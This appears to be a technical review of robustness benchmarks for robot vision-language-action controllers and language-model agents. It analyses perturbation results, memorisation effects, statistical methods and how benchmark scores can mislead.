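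The rearrangements were probably large, because the guide calls the setting for the position test "use_swap" and gives the example of changing the positions of a cup and a bowl. If two objects trade places, a controller that has memorised a location will go to the wrong object. The guide also lists results for three more VLA models, MolmoAct, NORA and x-VLA, none of which completed more than 6% of runs in any suite's position test.

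A separate experiment moved objects in the Object suite along one axis of the table, in steps of 0.1 units. The success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units. $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed some runs up to about 0.4 units, then also fell to zero. If the unit is the metre, as is usual in this kind of simulator, 0.2 units is 20 centimetres, which is much larger than the "small offsets" the paper describes, although a person would handle it easily. It would also mean that the controllers could adjust their reach somewhat, since an arm repeating one fixed path would miss any object that moved further than the width of its gripper.

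Zhou and colleagues then looked at what the arm did when the scene no longer matched the instruction. They used the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" and made four changes:

1. When they replaced the bottle with a similar one that was not in the training data, the arm still completed the task.
2. When they replaced it with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.
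3. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where it usually stood and closed the gripper on nothing.
4. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the arm put the salad dressing in the basket as usual.

The run with the missing bottle is the most direct evidence of memorisation. The camera image contained no bottle, so the arm's target must have come from the rest of the scene or from memory. However, these examples come from a single task and don't show how often controllers behave this way.

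Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the controllers, although the paper's introduction describes "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing". $\pi_{0.5}$, for example, completed between 93% and 97% of runs with reworded instructions, against 93% to 98% with the original ones. A later part of the paper correctly describes the controllers as insensitive to wording. A few of the paper's averages are also wrong. The scores of $\pi_0$ for reworded instructions in the Object suite average 97%, but the table gives 90%.

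The results for changed surroundings may include faulty tests. According to the guide, replacing the surroundings sometimes makes the objects on the table move at random, for unknown reasons. OpenVLA completed 98% of these runs in the Goal suite and none in the Object suite. If the objects moved at random in these runs, the test changed much more than the background, and the failures in the Object suite may not be evidence of overfitting to the background.

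### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues later presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests a wider range of changes. It varies the layout of the objects, the position of the outside camera, the arm's starting posture, the instruction, the lighting, the background, and the quality of the image. These seven kinds of change are divided into 21 finer categories. Layout changes either move the target object or add distracting objects from a collection of 416. Image changes include fog and several kinds of blur.

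The suite also sorts its cases into five difficulty levels, according to how many of four VLA models solved them. All four models solved the cases in the lowest level, and none solved those in the highest. The levels help in comparing controllers, but they measure difficulty for models that all trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. A case in the highest level might be hard for any controller, or easy for one with more varied training.

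The table gives success rates in percent for three of the ten models, from the initial analysis by Fei and colleagues.

| Controller | Clean | Camera moved | Different starting posture | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |

The clean scores are within three points of each other and barely predict the results in the rest of the table. UniVLA nearly always failed when the camera moved but completed half its runs from a different posture, while $\pi_0$ did much worse from a different posture. Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 points, changing the posture by 60, rewording the instructions by 25 and changing the background by 23.

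Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of layout change and found the same weakness that LIBERO-PRO did. Five of the models, including $\pi_0$ and UniVLA, lost little performance when extra objects appeared on the table but much more when the target object moved. The models could evidently ignore distracting objects, so clutter alone doesn't explain their failures.

Several models also did well under changed lighting. The wrist camera may explain this, since three controllers still completed many runs in the earlier blackout test with only that camera working. It sits close to the gripper, where changes in the room's lighting affect the picture less. The models without a wrist camera, OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, lost between 50 and 72 points when the lighting changed.

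A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera had almost the same clean success rate, at 95.3%. Under changed lighting it scored 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for the version with the wrist camera, and with a moved camera it scored 16.8%, compared with 59.7%. The wrist camera helped so much with camera changes partly because the test moved only the outside camera, so the wrist view stayed the same. A high score on this test may therefore mean that the controller had a second, unperturbed view, not that it could interpret the scene from a new angle.

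### Why rewording seemed harmless

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when the instructions changed, although some of the rewordings were extreme. In one version of "push the plate to the front of the stove", the plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". A controller that succeeds with such an instruction might understand language well, pick out a few keywords, or not need the instruction at all. Fei and colleagues considered keywords an unlikely explanation because this kind of rewording replaces the names of the objects.

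They then gave the controllers a blank instruction. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before, so it could complete those tasks from the images alone. Its success with reworded instructions was therefore not evidence that it had understood them.

In another test, Fei and colleagues kept the scene but changed the instruction and the success rule. For example, a task to pick up the alphabet soup became a task to pick up the tomato sauce, which was already on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the recordings they examined, the arm carried out the original task. It fetched the alphabet soup when the new target was butter, and the butter when the new target was tomato sauce. In these tasks the controllers had apparently learned to associate each scene with one movement.

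The high scores under rewording were therefore a false sign of robustness. A rewording test can reveal poor language understanding only if the controller needs the instruction to know what to do. In the Object suite, the scene alone seems to have been enough to determine the task.

Unlike the other three suites, the Goal suite starts all ten tasks from the same arrangement. On the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of cases with reworded instructions in the Object suite but only 53.2% in the Goal suite. For $\pi_0$ the figures were 70.0% and 39.3%. Seven of the ten models had their lowest score for reworded instructions in the Goal suite. An average over all four suites hides this loss because the scenes in the other three may reveal the task.

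The Goal results also suggest that the models do not always ignore language. In LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA completed 98% of the unaltered Goal tasks, which it could hardly have done without using the instruction unless small differences in the starting scenes revealed the task. Fei and colleagues report that a blank instruction significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only in the Long suite, which they attribute to the greater need for guidance in long tasks. This is puzzling because, if the Goal tasks require the instruction, one would expect success to fall at least as much there.

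A possible explanation for most of these results is that the controllers use the instruction as a label for one of the tasks they have learned. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023, when controllers given an encoding of the full task description did no better than controllers given an encoding of the task's identification number. Such a controller can still recognise a close paraphrase. In LIBERO-PRO, where the rewordings were mild (such as "grab" for "pick up"), OpenVLA completed 98% of runs in the Goal suite. The longer and stranger rewordings in LIBERO-Plus would be harder to match to a known label. The same controller would not need the instruction in a scene it had seen with only one task.

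### Two changes at once

A robot that moves to another room will encounter a new background, different lighting and perhaps a slightly different camera angle, all at once. To see how such changes combine, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with six kinds of perturbation, alone and in pairs, with 2,000 runs for each. They left out changes to the instruction because the scores for those changes were misleading.

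For a pair of perturbations $i$ and $j$, let $D_i$ be 1 if a run includes perturbation $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and define $D_j$ in the same way. There are four conditions, with success rates $s_{00}$ (neither perturbation), $s_{10}$ (only $i$), $s_{01}$ (only $j$) and $s_{11}$ (both). If each condition has the same number of runs, the share of all successful runs that comes from condition $ab$ is

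$$p_{ab} = \frac{s_{ab}}{s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11}}$$

The compositionality gap is the covariance of $D_i$ and $D_j$ among the successful runs:

$$\Delta_{ij} = p_{11} - (p_{10} + p_{11})(p_{01} + p_{11})$$

The product on the right is the share of successes that would come from runs with both perturbations if the two were independent. A negative gap means that successes under both perturbations are rarer than that. Because the four shares add up to 1, the formula simplifies to $p_{00}\,p_{11} - p_{10}\,p_{01}$, which is zero exactly when

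$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \times \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

In other words, the gap is zero when the relative robustness to the pair equals the product of the relative robustness to each perturbation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller succeeds in 90% of clean runs, 60% with a moved camera, 60% in dim light and 30% with both. The four rates add up to 240, so the shares are:

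$$p_{11} = \frac{30}{240} = 0.125 \qquad\qquad p_{10} + p_{11} = p_{01} + p_{11} = \frac{60 + 30}{240} = 0.375$$

$$\Delta = 0.125 - 0.375 \times 0.375 \approx -0.016$$

The gap corresponds to a sizeable loss, though it looks tiny because it is a difference between shares. Each perturbation alone leaves two thirds of the clean successes. If the effects multiplied, both together would leave four ninths, a success rate of 40% rather than 30%.

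All 15 pairs in the experiment had a negative gap. Fei and colleagues checked each one with a chi-squared test, which estimates how likely a deviation of that size would be if the perturbations were independent. The probability was below 5% for 12 pairs, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in 15 tests. The other three pairs all involved lighting.

The largest shortfall came from combining a new background with a moved camera. OpenVLA-OFT completed 85.75% of runs with the new background, 57.30% with the moved camera and 37.70% with both. If its clean success rate is taken as 97.1%, the multiplication rule predicts 50.6% for the combination. The new background lowered success by about 11 points on its own, but by nearly 20 when the camera had also moved. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a controller look more robust than it would be in a new room.

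Fei and colleagues conclude that the perturbations interfere with each other inside the network because it has not learned to represent them separately. A simpler explanation also fits the data. If each perturbation makes the arm's reach slightly less accurate, the arm may tolerate one error but miss the object when two add up, even if the network processes the perturbations separately.

Whether a pair of changes did worse than expected also depends on the rule for combining their effects. Moving the camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 40 points, and changing the arm's starting posture lowered it by 58. Adding these losses predicts a success rate of about zero for the pair, while multiplying the effects predicts 23%. The actual rate was 19%, which is better than the first prediction but worse than the second.

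### Small perturbations or new tasks?

A developer could object that these suites test things the controllers were never trained to do. Fifty demonstrations with the bowl in nearly the same place do little to teach a network what to do when the bowl is somewhere else. On this view, the low scores reflect the limits of the training data rather than a fault in what the controllers learned from it.

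The objection is right about the tests that set a new goal, because a perturbation, by definition, leaves the goal unchanged. The three controllers in LIBERO-PRO completed at most 2% of these runs in any suite, averaged over the results for each task, but this is a failure to do a new task. The paper's formula for the test also appears to contain an error. It changes the success rule but not the instruction, so a controller could pass only by accident. The example in the guide changes the instruction as well, from picking up a mug to picking up butter, so the error may be only in the formula.

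In another test by Zhou and colleagues, the model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. This shows that it could not combine two learned skills. Since it had not learned the combined task, this failure also doesn't show that an earlier success depended on incidental features.

The objection is weaker for moved objects, because the goal is the same and the arm needs the same skill. Difficulty doesn't explain all the failures either. OpenVLA failed every run on the four Goal tasks where $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded at least 88% of the time, so those tests were valid. On the 31 tasks where $\pi_{0.5}$ also did badly, there is no successful controller to compare with. The Spatial suite's instructions identify a bowl by the objects next to it, so swapping objects could change which bowl an instruction describes. LIBERO-Plus avoids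 this problem by preserving the relations that identify the target, and its models still succeeded much less often when the target moved.

Some camera changes in LIBERO-Plus are not small, reaching up to 75°, but the task usually remains achievable. $\pi_0$-fast, a version of $\pi_0$ that encodes its actions as compressed tokens, completed 66.4% of the runs with a moved camera, compared with 15.8% for $\pi_0$. Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on varied camera angles also removed most of its drop in performance. The failures of $\pi_0$ therefore reflect its training or design more than the difficulty of the tests, although the comparison doesn't show whether training or design is responsible.

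The arm's behaviour when it failed is the evidence that best withstands the objection. An unfamiliar scene or instruction can make an arm hesitate or miss, but it doesn't explain why an arm told to fetch the butter would successfully fetch the alphabet soup. To make that error, the arm must carry out a working movement that is triggered by the scene and unaffected by the instruction. The run in which the gripper closed on empty space also suggests a memorised movement, but it is one example, whereas Fei and colleagues saw the arm repeat the original task in several scenes. Their recordings come from the Object suite, so they are strong evidence of memorised movements there and weaker evidence for the Goal suite, where the controllers needed the instruction to choose among ten tasks.

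## Later robot tests with new kinds of perturbation

Once LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus were available, developers could tune controllers to score well on them. A controller that scores better on one of these suites may have become more robust in general, or it may only have learned the kinds of change that the suite contains. Several tests from 2026 help distinguish these cases by adding changes that the 2025 suites left out, such as a miscalibrated arm or a slow control loop.

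### Scores with and without training on perturbations

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on varied runs. The retrained version did well on LIBERO-Plus cases with a moved camera but badly on those with a new starting posture, which the extra training data did not include.

*RoboSeed* trained ABot-M0 on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and tested it on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus cases without further training. ABot-M0 completed 65.67% of the camera cases, 27 percentage points fewer than the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, but 60.77% of the posture cases, 30 percentage points more. A leaderboard that lists both controllers without stating their training data would therefore mix two different measurements.

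ABot-M0's overall success rate was 80.03%, compared with 96.75% on standard LIBERO. The camera and posture cases were still its weakest categories, followed by object layout at 79.08% and reworded instructions at 83.86%. Its posture score is well above those of the ten models from 2025, none of which exceeded 50.3% in Fei and colleagues' initial analysis. Progress with cameras has been smaller, since one of those models, $\pi_0$-fast, had already reached 66.4%. ABot-M0 includes a separate network that extracts the scene's geometry from the images, which might help with a moved camera, but *RoboSeed* doesn't report a LIBERO-Plus score without this network.

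Success fell most in the Goal suite, from 97.60% to 75.38%. Each case had only one run, so the results are weak evidence about any single case. The output files contained duplicate results for 101 cases. Only three pairs disagreed, and counting all three as successes or failures changes the overall score by at most 0.03 points.

### LIBERO-RIG: the same task on a different robot setup

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the robot's hardware and setup but left the tasks unchanged. They made eleven kinds of change at five levels of severity, giving 210 combinations of change, level and LIBERO suite. They tested eight controllers on all four suites and a ninth, LingBot-VA, on the Long suite only. Each controller had 500 runs per combination, for a total of 881,500 runs.

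Four of the changes do not alter the camera images for a given position of the arm and objects: rotating the arm's commands, changing their strength, changing the control rate, and adding noise to the arm's reported position. The other seven alter at least one camera view, though worn or oversized gripper pads are visible only in close views from the wrist camera.

The table gives success rates in percent. The third column shows the average for the eight controllers at the middle level. The last two columns show averages over all five levels for OpenVLA-OFT and for OFT-Plus, the version that Fei and colleagues retrained on perturbations.

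| Change | Mildest to harshest | Eight controllers, level 3 | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside camera moves around the scene | 5° to 50°, and up to 1.6 times nearer or further | 44.8 | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Outside camera turns in place | 2° to 25° | 59.6 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Robot's base shifts and turns | 1 cm and 2° to 15 cm and 25° | 69.2 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| Arm's commands rotate (camera-to-arm miscalibration) | 2° to 25° | 75.2 | 67.3 | 66.3 |
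| Outside camera's field of view changes | 2° to 18° wider or narrower | 77.7 | 87.4 | 92.2 |
| Control rate differs from 20 Hz | 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 Hz at levels 1 to 5 | 78.6 | 66.1 | 65.3 |
| Table is higher or lower (two suites) | 1 to 10 cm | 84.6 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| Gripper pads shrink or grow | 5% to 25% | 84.6 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Wrist camera turns and slides | 1° and 2 mm to 15° and 30 mm | 89.0 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
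| Commands are too strong or too weak | 5% to 50% | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Noise in the arm's reported position | 2 mm and 0.5° to 50 mm and 8° | 93.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |

On the unperturbed tasks, the nine controllers had success rates of 83.8% to 97.6%. The paper's conclusion gives the range as 93% to 98%, which contradicts its results. The average for the eight controllers fell from 93.2% on the unperturbed tasks to 91.4% at the first level, and then to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the next four levels.

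### Checking that the tests were fair

Cui and colleagues initially planned to discard as invalid any test condition where a scripted controller did badly. For changes to the control rate, base position and table height, this controller followed the path of a human demonstration while correcting for the arm's true position. The controller failed to certify 30 conditions or parts of conditions. In 29 of these, at least one VLA model kept 30% or more of its normal success rate on the same runs. In the other, four models succeeded 20 times in total. Cui and colleagues therefore kept all the conditions. Discarding the uncertified ones would have raised average scores and removed some of the conditions that best distinguished the controllers.

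In 5% of the runs with camera changes, an object that the task required was almost never visible, mostly because it was outside the picture. But this can't explain the largest failures. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in the Goal suite fell to 23% at the fourth level of camera movement, although every relevant object stayed in view.

### How certain the differences are

Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 runs on ten tasks carry less information than 500 independent trials. To allow for this, Cui and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap. They repeatedly drew ten tasks at random from each suite, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each chosen task, and recalculated the success rate. The middle 95% of 5,000 recalculations gives the confidence interval, which for the third level is 74.2% to 78.9%. Treating every run as independent gives an interval of 76.5% to 76.9%,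 which is about twelve times too narrow.

A permutation test checked whether the eleven changes really differ in how much harm they do. The test shuffles the labels of the changes within each controller and suite, then measures how far apart the averages are. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles produce a spread at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of 10,000 shuffles gave a test statistic as large as the observed one, so $p = 1/10{,}001$. Pairwise tests, corrected for 55 comparisons, found significant differences between 35 pairs of changes. At the third level, the averages for turning the outside camera and changing the control rate were 19 points apart, but the difference was not significant because some controllers did worse with one change and some with the other. The difference between command strength and position noise was only 2.3 points, but it was significant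 because it was similar for most controllers.

Cui and colleagues called a level harmless only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of perturbed to clean success lay above 0.95. Only the first level passed, with an interval of 0.978 to 0.984. The second level's interval was 0.896 to 0.916. All these results apply only to the tested controllers, and ten tasks per suite may be too few for the intervals to be fully reliable.

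### What OFT-Plus learned from its training

OFT-Plus has the same network design as OpenVLA-OFT and almost the same clean score, so the difference between them shows the effect of the additional training. That training improved success by 19.7 points when the outside camera was moved, 16.6 when it was rotated and 4.8 when its field of view changed. For the other eight changes, the two controllers were never more than two points apart.

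The camera gains are good evidence that OFT-Plus learned more than the particular cases in LIBERO-Plus. A different team chose these camera positions by a different rule. At the harshest level of camera movement, OFT-Plus completed 58% of runs, compared with 28% for OpenVLA-OFT. This partly addresses the concern that the training cameras were only about 5° from the test cameras in LIBERO-Plus.

Cui and colleagues conclude that visual training doesn't help with faults that the cameras can't see. Their results suggest a broader limit, because OFT-Plus also gained almost nothing when the wrist camera moved, the base shifted or the table changed height, all of which alter the images. Its training had varied the outside camera but not the wrist camera, and its gains were similarly narrow. OpenVLA-OFT already completed 96.4% of runs with position noise, which left little room for improvement, but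 there was plenty of room with a shifted base.

Training on perturbations can also make a controller worse at other tasks. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations from the Spatial and Object suites, replayed with randomly placed cameras. The controller became more robust to camera changes in those suites, but its clean success in the Long suite fell to 69%. A second training mixture with more long tasks brought this back to 85% but lost most of the gains in camera robustness. Neither version beat the original controller on the pilot's overall robustness score.

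$\pi_{0.5}$ had the highest average in LIBERO-RIG, at 84.6%, versus 79.6% for OFT-Plus. It equalled OFT-Plus when the outside camera turned and did much better with a shifted base (78.3% versus 60.8%). This could mean that varied training data from many robots gives broader robustness than perturbed copies of the LIBERO tasks. But the two models also have different designs, and $\pi_{0.5}$ observes the scene again after five actions rather than eight, which considerably affects the results of some tests.

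### When the fault lies outside the network

The tests with a slow control loop show how much the software around a controller matters. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time and executes all of them before it uses another camera image. This takes 0.4 seconds at the normal rate of 20 Hz, but 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. Each command also acts for longer at 5 Hz. In one recorded sequence, the same eight actions moved the gripper 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm, so the arm would overshoot before the network could correct it.

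At 5 Hz, OpenVLA-OFT kept 9.9% of its normal success rate. Giving it four times as long to finish raised this to only 20.6%, but having it use a new image every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80.3%. Since the network was unchanged, most of the failure came from acting for too long on an old image. A tester who saw only the original drop might have blamed overfitting to 20 Hz.

Cui and colleagues left delayed commands out of their benchmark for a similar reason. A delay of 0.4 seconds reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1% in the pilot, but the surrounding software can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before planning again. This works in LIBERO because the objects don't move by themselves.

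The form of a controller's output also matters. Most of the models output a movement relative to the arm's current position, whereas X-VLA outputs the position that the gripper should reach. When the arm's commands were rotated, X-VLA completed 96.8% of runs and the next best model 78.1%, likely because a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting its error, while errors in relative movements can accumulate. X-VLA completed only 29.5% of runs when the outside camera moved, so robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another.

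### LIBERO-MOR: 22 perturbations

LIBERO-MOR covers a wider range of perturbations. Chen and colleagues tested seven controllers with ten changes to the images, four to the instruction, three to the robot's reports of its own state, three to its actions and two to the scene, each at mild, medium and strong settings. They compared each controller's perturbed runs with 200 clean runs that used the same tasks, random seeds and starting states. The tests took 93,800 runs in total.

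| Controller | Clean success | Perturbed success | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.00% | 62.68% | 64.62% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% | 62.30% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% | 60.40% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 52.29% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 62.06% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 52.58% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 50.23% |

CogACT rose from fifth on the clean tasks to third on the perturbed ones, while the other six models stayed in the same order. The clean ranking was unreliable because the one-point gap between AVA-VLA and CogACT was only two runs out of 200. On the perturbed tasks, CogACT led AVA-VLA by nearly nine points.

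The most damaging perturbation was occlusion, which covers part of the image with a random shape. Under occlusion, the controllers kept on average 32.7% of their success rate on unperturbed images. The strongest setting covers 40% of the image and may hide the object the robot needs. Chen and colleagues confirmed that every run finished and used the original success rule, but this does not show that every task was still possible.

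The overall score gives each perturbation equal weight, so changes to the images make up ten of its 22 parts. A team whose robots have slow network connections, though, would care more about the results for delayed actions.

### Two controllers that failed with an extra clause

One perturbation kept the original instruction and added one to three distracting clauses. With one extra clause, OpenVLA-OFT completed 0.5% of runs and AVA-VLA completed 1.5%. The other five controllers kept about 60% to 73% of their success rate without the added clauses, so the tasks were still possible.

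OpenVLA-OFT's result is strange because the model handled much worse damage to the text, completing 58% of runs when random errors affected 24% of the characters. Fei and colleagues also found that it could complete the Object suite with no instruction, so it would have done better by ignoring the text than it did with the extra clause. It may have acted on the added words, or failed to match the longer instruction to any task from its training. The test software may also have formatted the text incorrectly. Recordings of the failed runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

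### When a stronger perturbation did less harm

Severity curves plot success against the strength of a perturbation, and they can show thresholds that an average hides. UniVLA completed 52.5% of runs with slightly out-of-focus images but only 2.0% at the medium setting. With motion blur, it completed only 4.0% at the mildest setting. Testing only strong blur would have produced nearly the same score for both kinds.

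Success rates sometimes rise as the perturbation grows. When Chen and colleagues removed more of the robot's readings of its own state, GR00T-N1.7's success rate rose from 59.5% to 61.5% and then 64.5%. Each setting has 200 runs, so changes of a few points could easily be chance. But $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 75.5% of runs with one extra object on the table, 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five, a rise too large to plausibly be chance.

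In a similar case from LIBERO-RIG, a controller called Cosmos Policy completed 70.6% of runs in the Object suite when the outside camera moved by 20°, 83.2% at 35° and 91.2% at 50°, so passing a strong test doesn't guarantee that a controller can handle a milder one. Such reversals are exceptions in LIBERO-RIG. Cui and colleagues examined 304 curves, leaving out the control rate because its levels are not in order of difficulty. In 222 of those curves, success never rose from one level to the next.

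### The 220-step limit and a possible fault in the scores

Chen and colleagues stopped every run after 220 steps. Cui and colleagues use this limit for the Spatial suite, where the robot only moves one bowl, so it seems short for the Long suite. But it can't have reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s clean score by much, because this controller failed only six of its 200 clean runs and so completed at least 44 of the 50 in the Long suite. Its clean score of 97.0% is also close to the 96.9% in LIBERO-RIG.

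The limit may have affected other controllers more. UniVLA's clean score was 79.0%, compared with 95.2% in the tests by Fei and colleagues, and OpenVLA-OFT's was about four points lower than in LIBERO-RIG. But the test software also differed, and Chen and colleagues report no runs with another limit.

The perturbed scores are more puzzling. Saving the images as high-quality JPEG files, a change a person would barely notice, reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 97.0% to 74.5%. Apart from the tests with extra objects, it never scored above 76.5% in any perturbed setting. In those same settings, the best results for OpenVLA-OFT, TBD-VLA, GR00T-N1.7 and UniVLA were between 72% and 76% of their clean scores. In LIBERO-RIG, by contrast, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 97% of runs after the outside camera turned by 5°. The mildest camera shift in LIBERO-MOR, at most 5° and 1 cm, reduced its success to 68.5%.

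Three quarters is also the share of tasks outside the Long suite, so the step limit may have stopped most Long tasks in the perturbed runs but not in the clean ones. This explanation doesn't fit $\pi_{0.5}$'s 93.0% with five extra objects, unless those runs had a different limit. Results for each suite would help settle the question. For now, the sizes of the drops in LIBERO-MOR are doubtful, but comparisons between perturbations for the same controller are probably safer.

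The two benchmarks also gave different results for noise in the robot's reported position. With 5 cm of noise, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94.7% of runs in LIBERO-RIG and 11.5% in LIBERO-MOR, although both teams used the same published version of the model. LIBERO-MOR added more noise to the reported angle, but success stayed at 97.0% in the Spatial suite when Cui and colleagues replaced the readings entirely.

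They did find a large effect when the noise reached the software that drives the arm's joints, because the arm then made real errors in its movements. With 2 cm of noise, success fell from 96.0% to 47.0%. If the noise in LIBERO-MOR also reached that software, this could explain the conflict. That possibility also makes it less certain that OpenVLA-OFT failed with zeroed position readings because it relied on them.

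### How a perturbation suite can be overfitted

A published suite can become part of the training conditions. Developers can train on cases from the same generator, as Fei and colleagues did openly, or try many versions of a controller and keep the one that scores best. Selecting by score can overfit the controller to the suite even if no perturbed run enters the training data.

New cases from the same generator can show whether a controller memorised particular cases. To find out whether its robustness is general, testers need held-out families, which are kinds of perturbation that played no part in training or in choosing between versions. The comparison of OFT-Plus and OpenVLA-OFT comes close to such a test. For the three changes to the outside camera, which resemble its training, the average gain was

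$$\frac{19.7 + 16.6 + 4.8}{3} = 13.7 \text{ points}$$

For the other eight changes, OFT-Plus averaged 77.3% and OpenVLA-OFT 77.5%. Across all eleven changes, OFT-Plus led by 3.5 points, which by itself would suggest a modest general improvement.

Success with new starting postures in LIBERO-Plus rose by 8.6 points, so some improvement may carry over to untrained changes, but much less than the camera scores suggest. A stricter experiment would retrain the same controller several times, leaving out a different family of perturbations each time, and test each version on the family it had missed. If success on the missed family rose nearly as much as when that family was included, the training would have produced general robustness.

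The training can be useful even though its gains are narrow. A company whose only problem is cameras that get knocked out of place could reasonably choose OFT-Plus. But the model's LIBERO-Plus score is a poor basis for predicting how well it will work with a worn gripper or a miscalibrated arm.

### Evidence from real robots

LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR ran only in simulation, with one type of arm. Cui and colleagues don't claim that their severity levels match the drift of real equipment. They also note that their position-noise test is milder than a real sensor fault, because a real fault would affect both the network and the arm's movements.

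*See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces each camera image from 256 pieces of visual information to 16 or fewer before the controller chooses an action. On standard LIBERO, this raised $\pi_0$'s average success only from 94.4% to 96.0%. The paper also reports a 28.6% improvement on a real robot in conditions outside the training data, using a smaller model called SmolVLA.

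This is consistent with the idea that standard scores can hide differences in robustness, although the simulated and real tests used different models. It doesn't show whether the rankings from the simulated suites hold on real robots. Testing that would require running the same controllers with matching changes in both settings, such as turning the real and simulated cameras by 10° each.

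## Language-model agents and statistical tests for benchmark overfitting

A language-model agent is a controller whose observations and actions are mostly text. It reads a request, such as moving a flight to an earlier time, then calls software tools to look up and change records, and reads their replies until it signals that the task is done. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. Changes to text have no natural unit like centimetres or degrees, and changing a single word can alter the goal, so testers have to check that a perturbed request still has the same goal.

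### Small changes to requests, tools and screens

| Change | Example | How it can accidentally change the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | "End my plan" replaces "cancel my subscription" | The new wording drops a condition or gives away part of the answer |
| Reordered or reformatted fields | A flight record shows "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" | A date such as 03/04 becomes ambiguous |
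| Renamed tool or parameter | "reservation_id" becomes "reservationId" | The new name means something else or leaves out information |
| Delayed or failed tool call | A search returns a timeout error | The fault never clears, or the delay uses up the time limit |
| Moved button or new window | A pop-up covers part of a web page | The agent can no longer reach the button it needs |

Such accidents are easy to make. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had GPT-4o reword benchmark questions in the style of a hurried user. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. Their harshest setting for tools, which they did not use in the main tests, shortens "basic_economy" to "Y". Airlines normally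 use that code for full-fare economy, so an agent could reasonably apply the rules for the wrong fare.

Tool faults can make a task impossible. One fault listed in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) is a suspended account, which retrying will not fix. *AgentHijack* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes network errors, and no agent can finish an online task until the connection works again.

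Changes to the screen affect some agents much more than others. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that pop-ups, slow connections and page layouts that differ between visitors can break an agent that finds buttons by fixed rules. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual changes reduced the success of Claude Computer Use by 6.6% and that of Browser-Use by 41.4%. Claude Computer Use may be less affected because it clicks on screen coordinates without first having to match its target to a page element, but *RealGUINoise* cautions that this alone doesn't explain the differences. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that most such tests use artificial or temporary changes and so omit lasting differences between users' settings.

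### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which counts a run as a success only if the booking database ends in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

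Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on every unchanged task. They also tested five rewordings of each task, reformatted the tools' inputs and outputs, and made tool calls fail at random. Their score for each kind of perturbation is relative robustness, capped at 1.

Most models scored close to 1 with reformatted tools and with tool faults. Rewording lowered scores more. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less damage in τ-bench because the agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, whereas in GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search.

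They find it counterintuitive that models handled technical failures better than rewording. But the fault test may have been mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, and according to the published pseudocode, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before the agent saw an error. The chance that a call returned an error to the agent was therefore

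$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

An agent that made ten calls would get no errors in about 81% of runs. The paper's text attributes the retries to the agent, so the pseudocode may not match what the software did.

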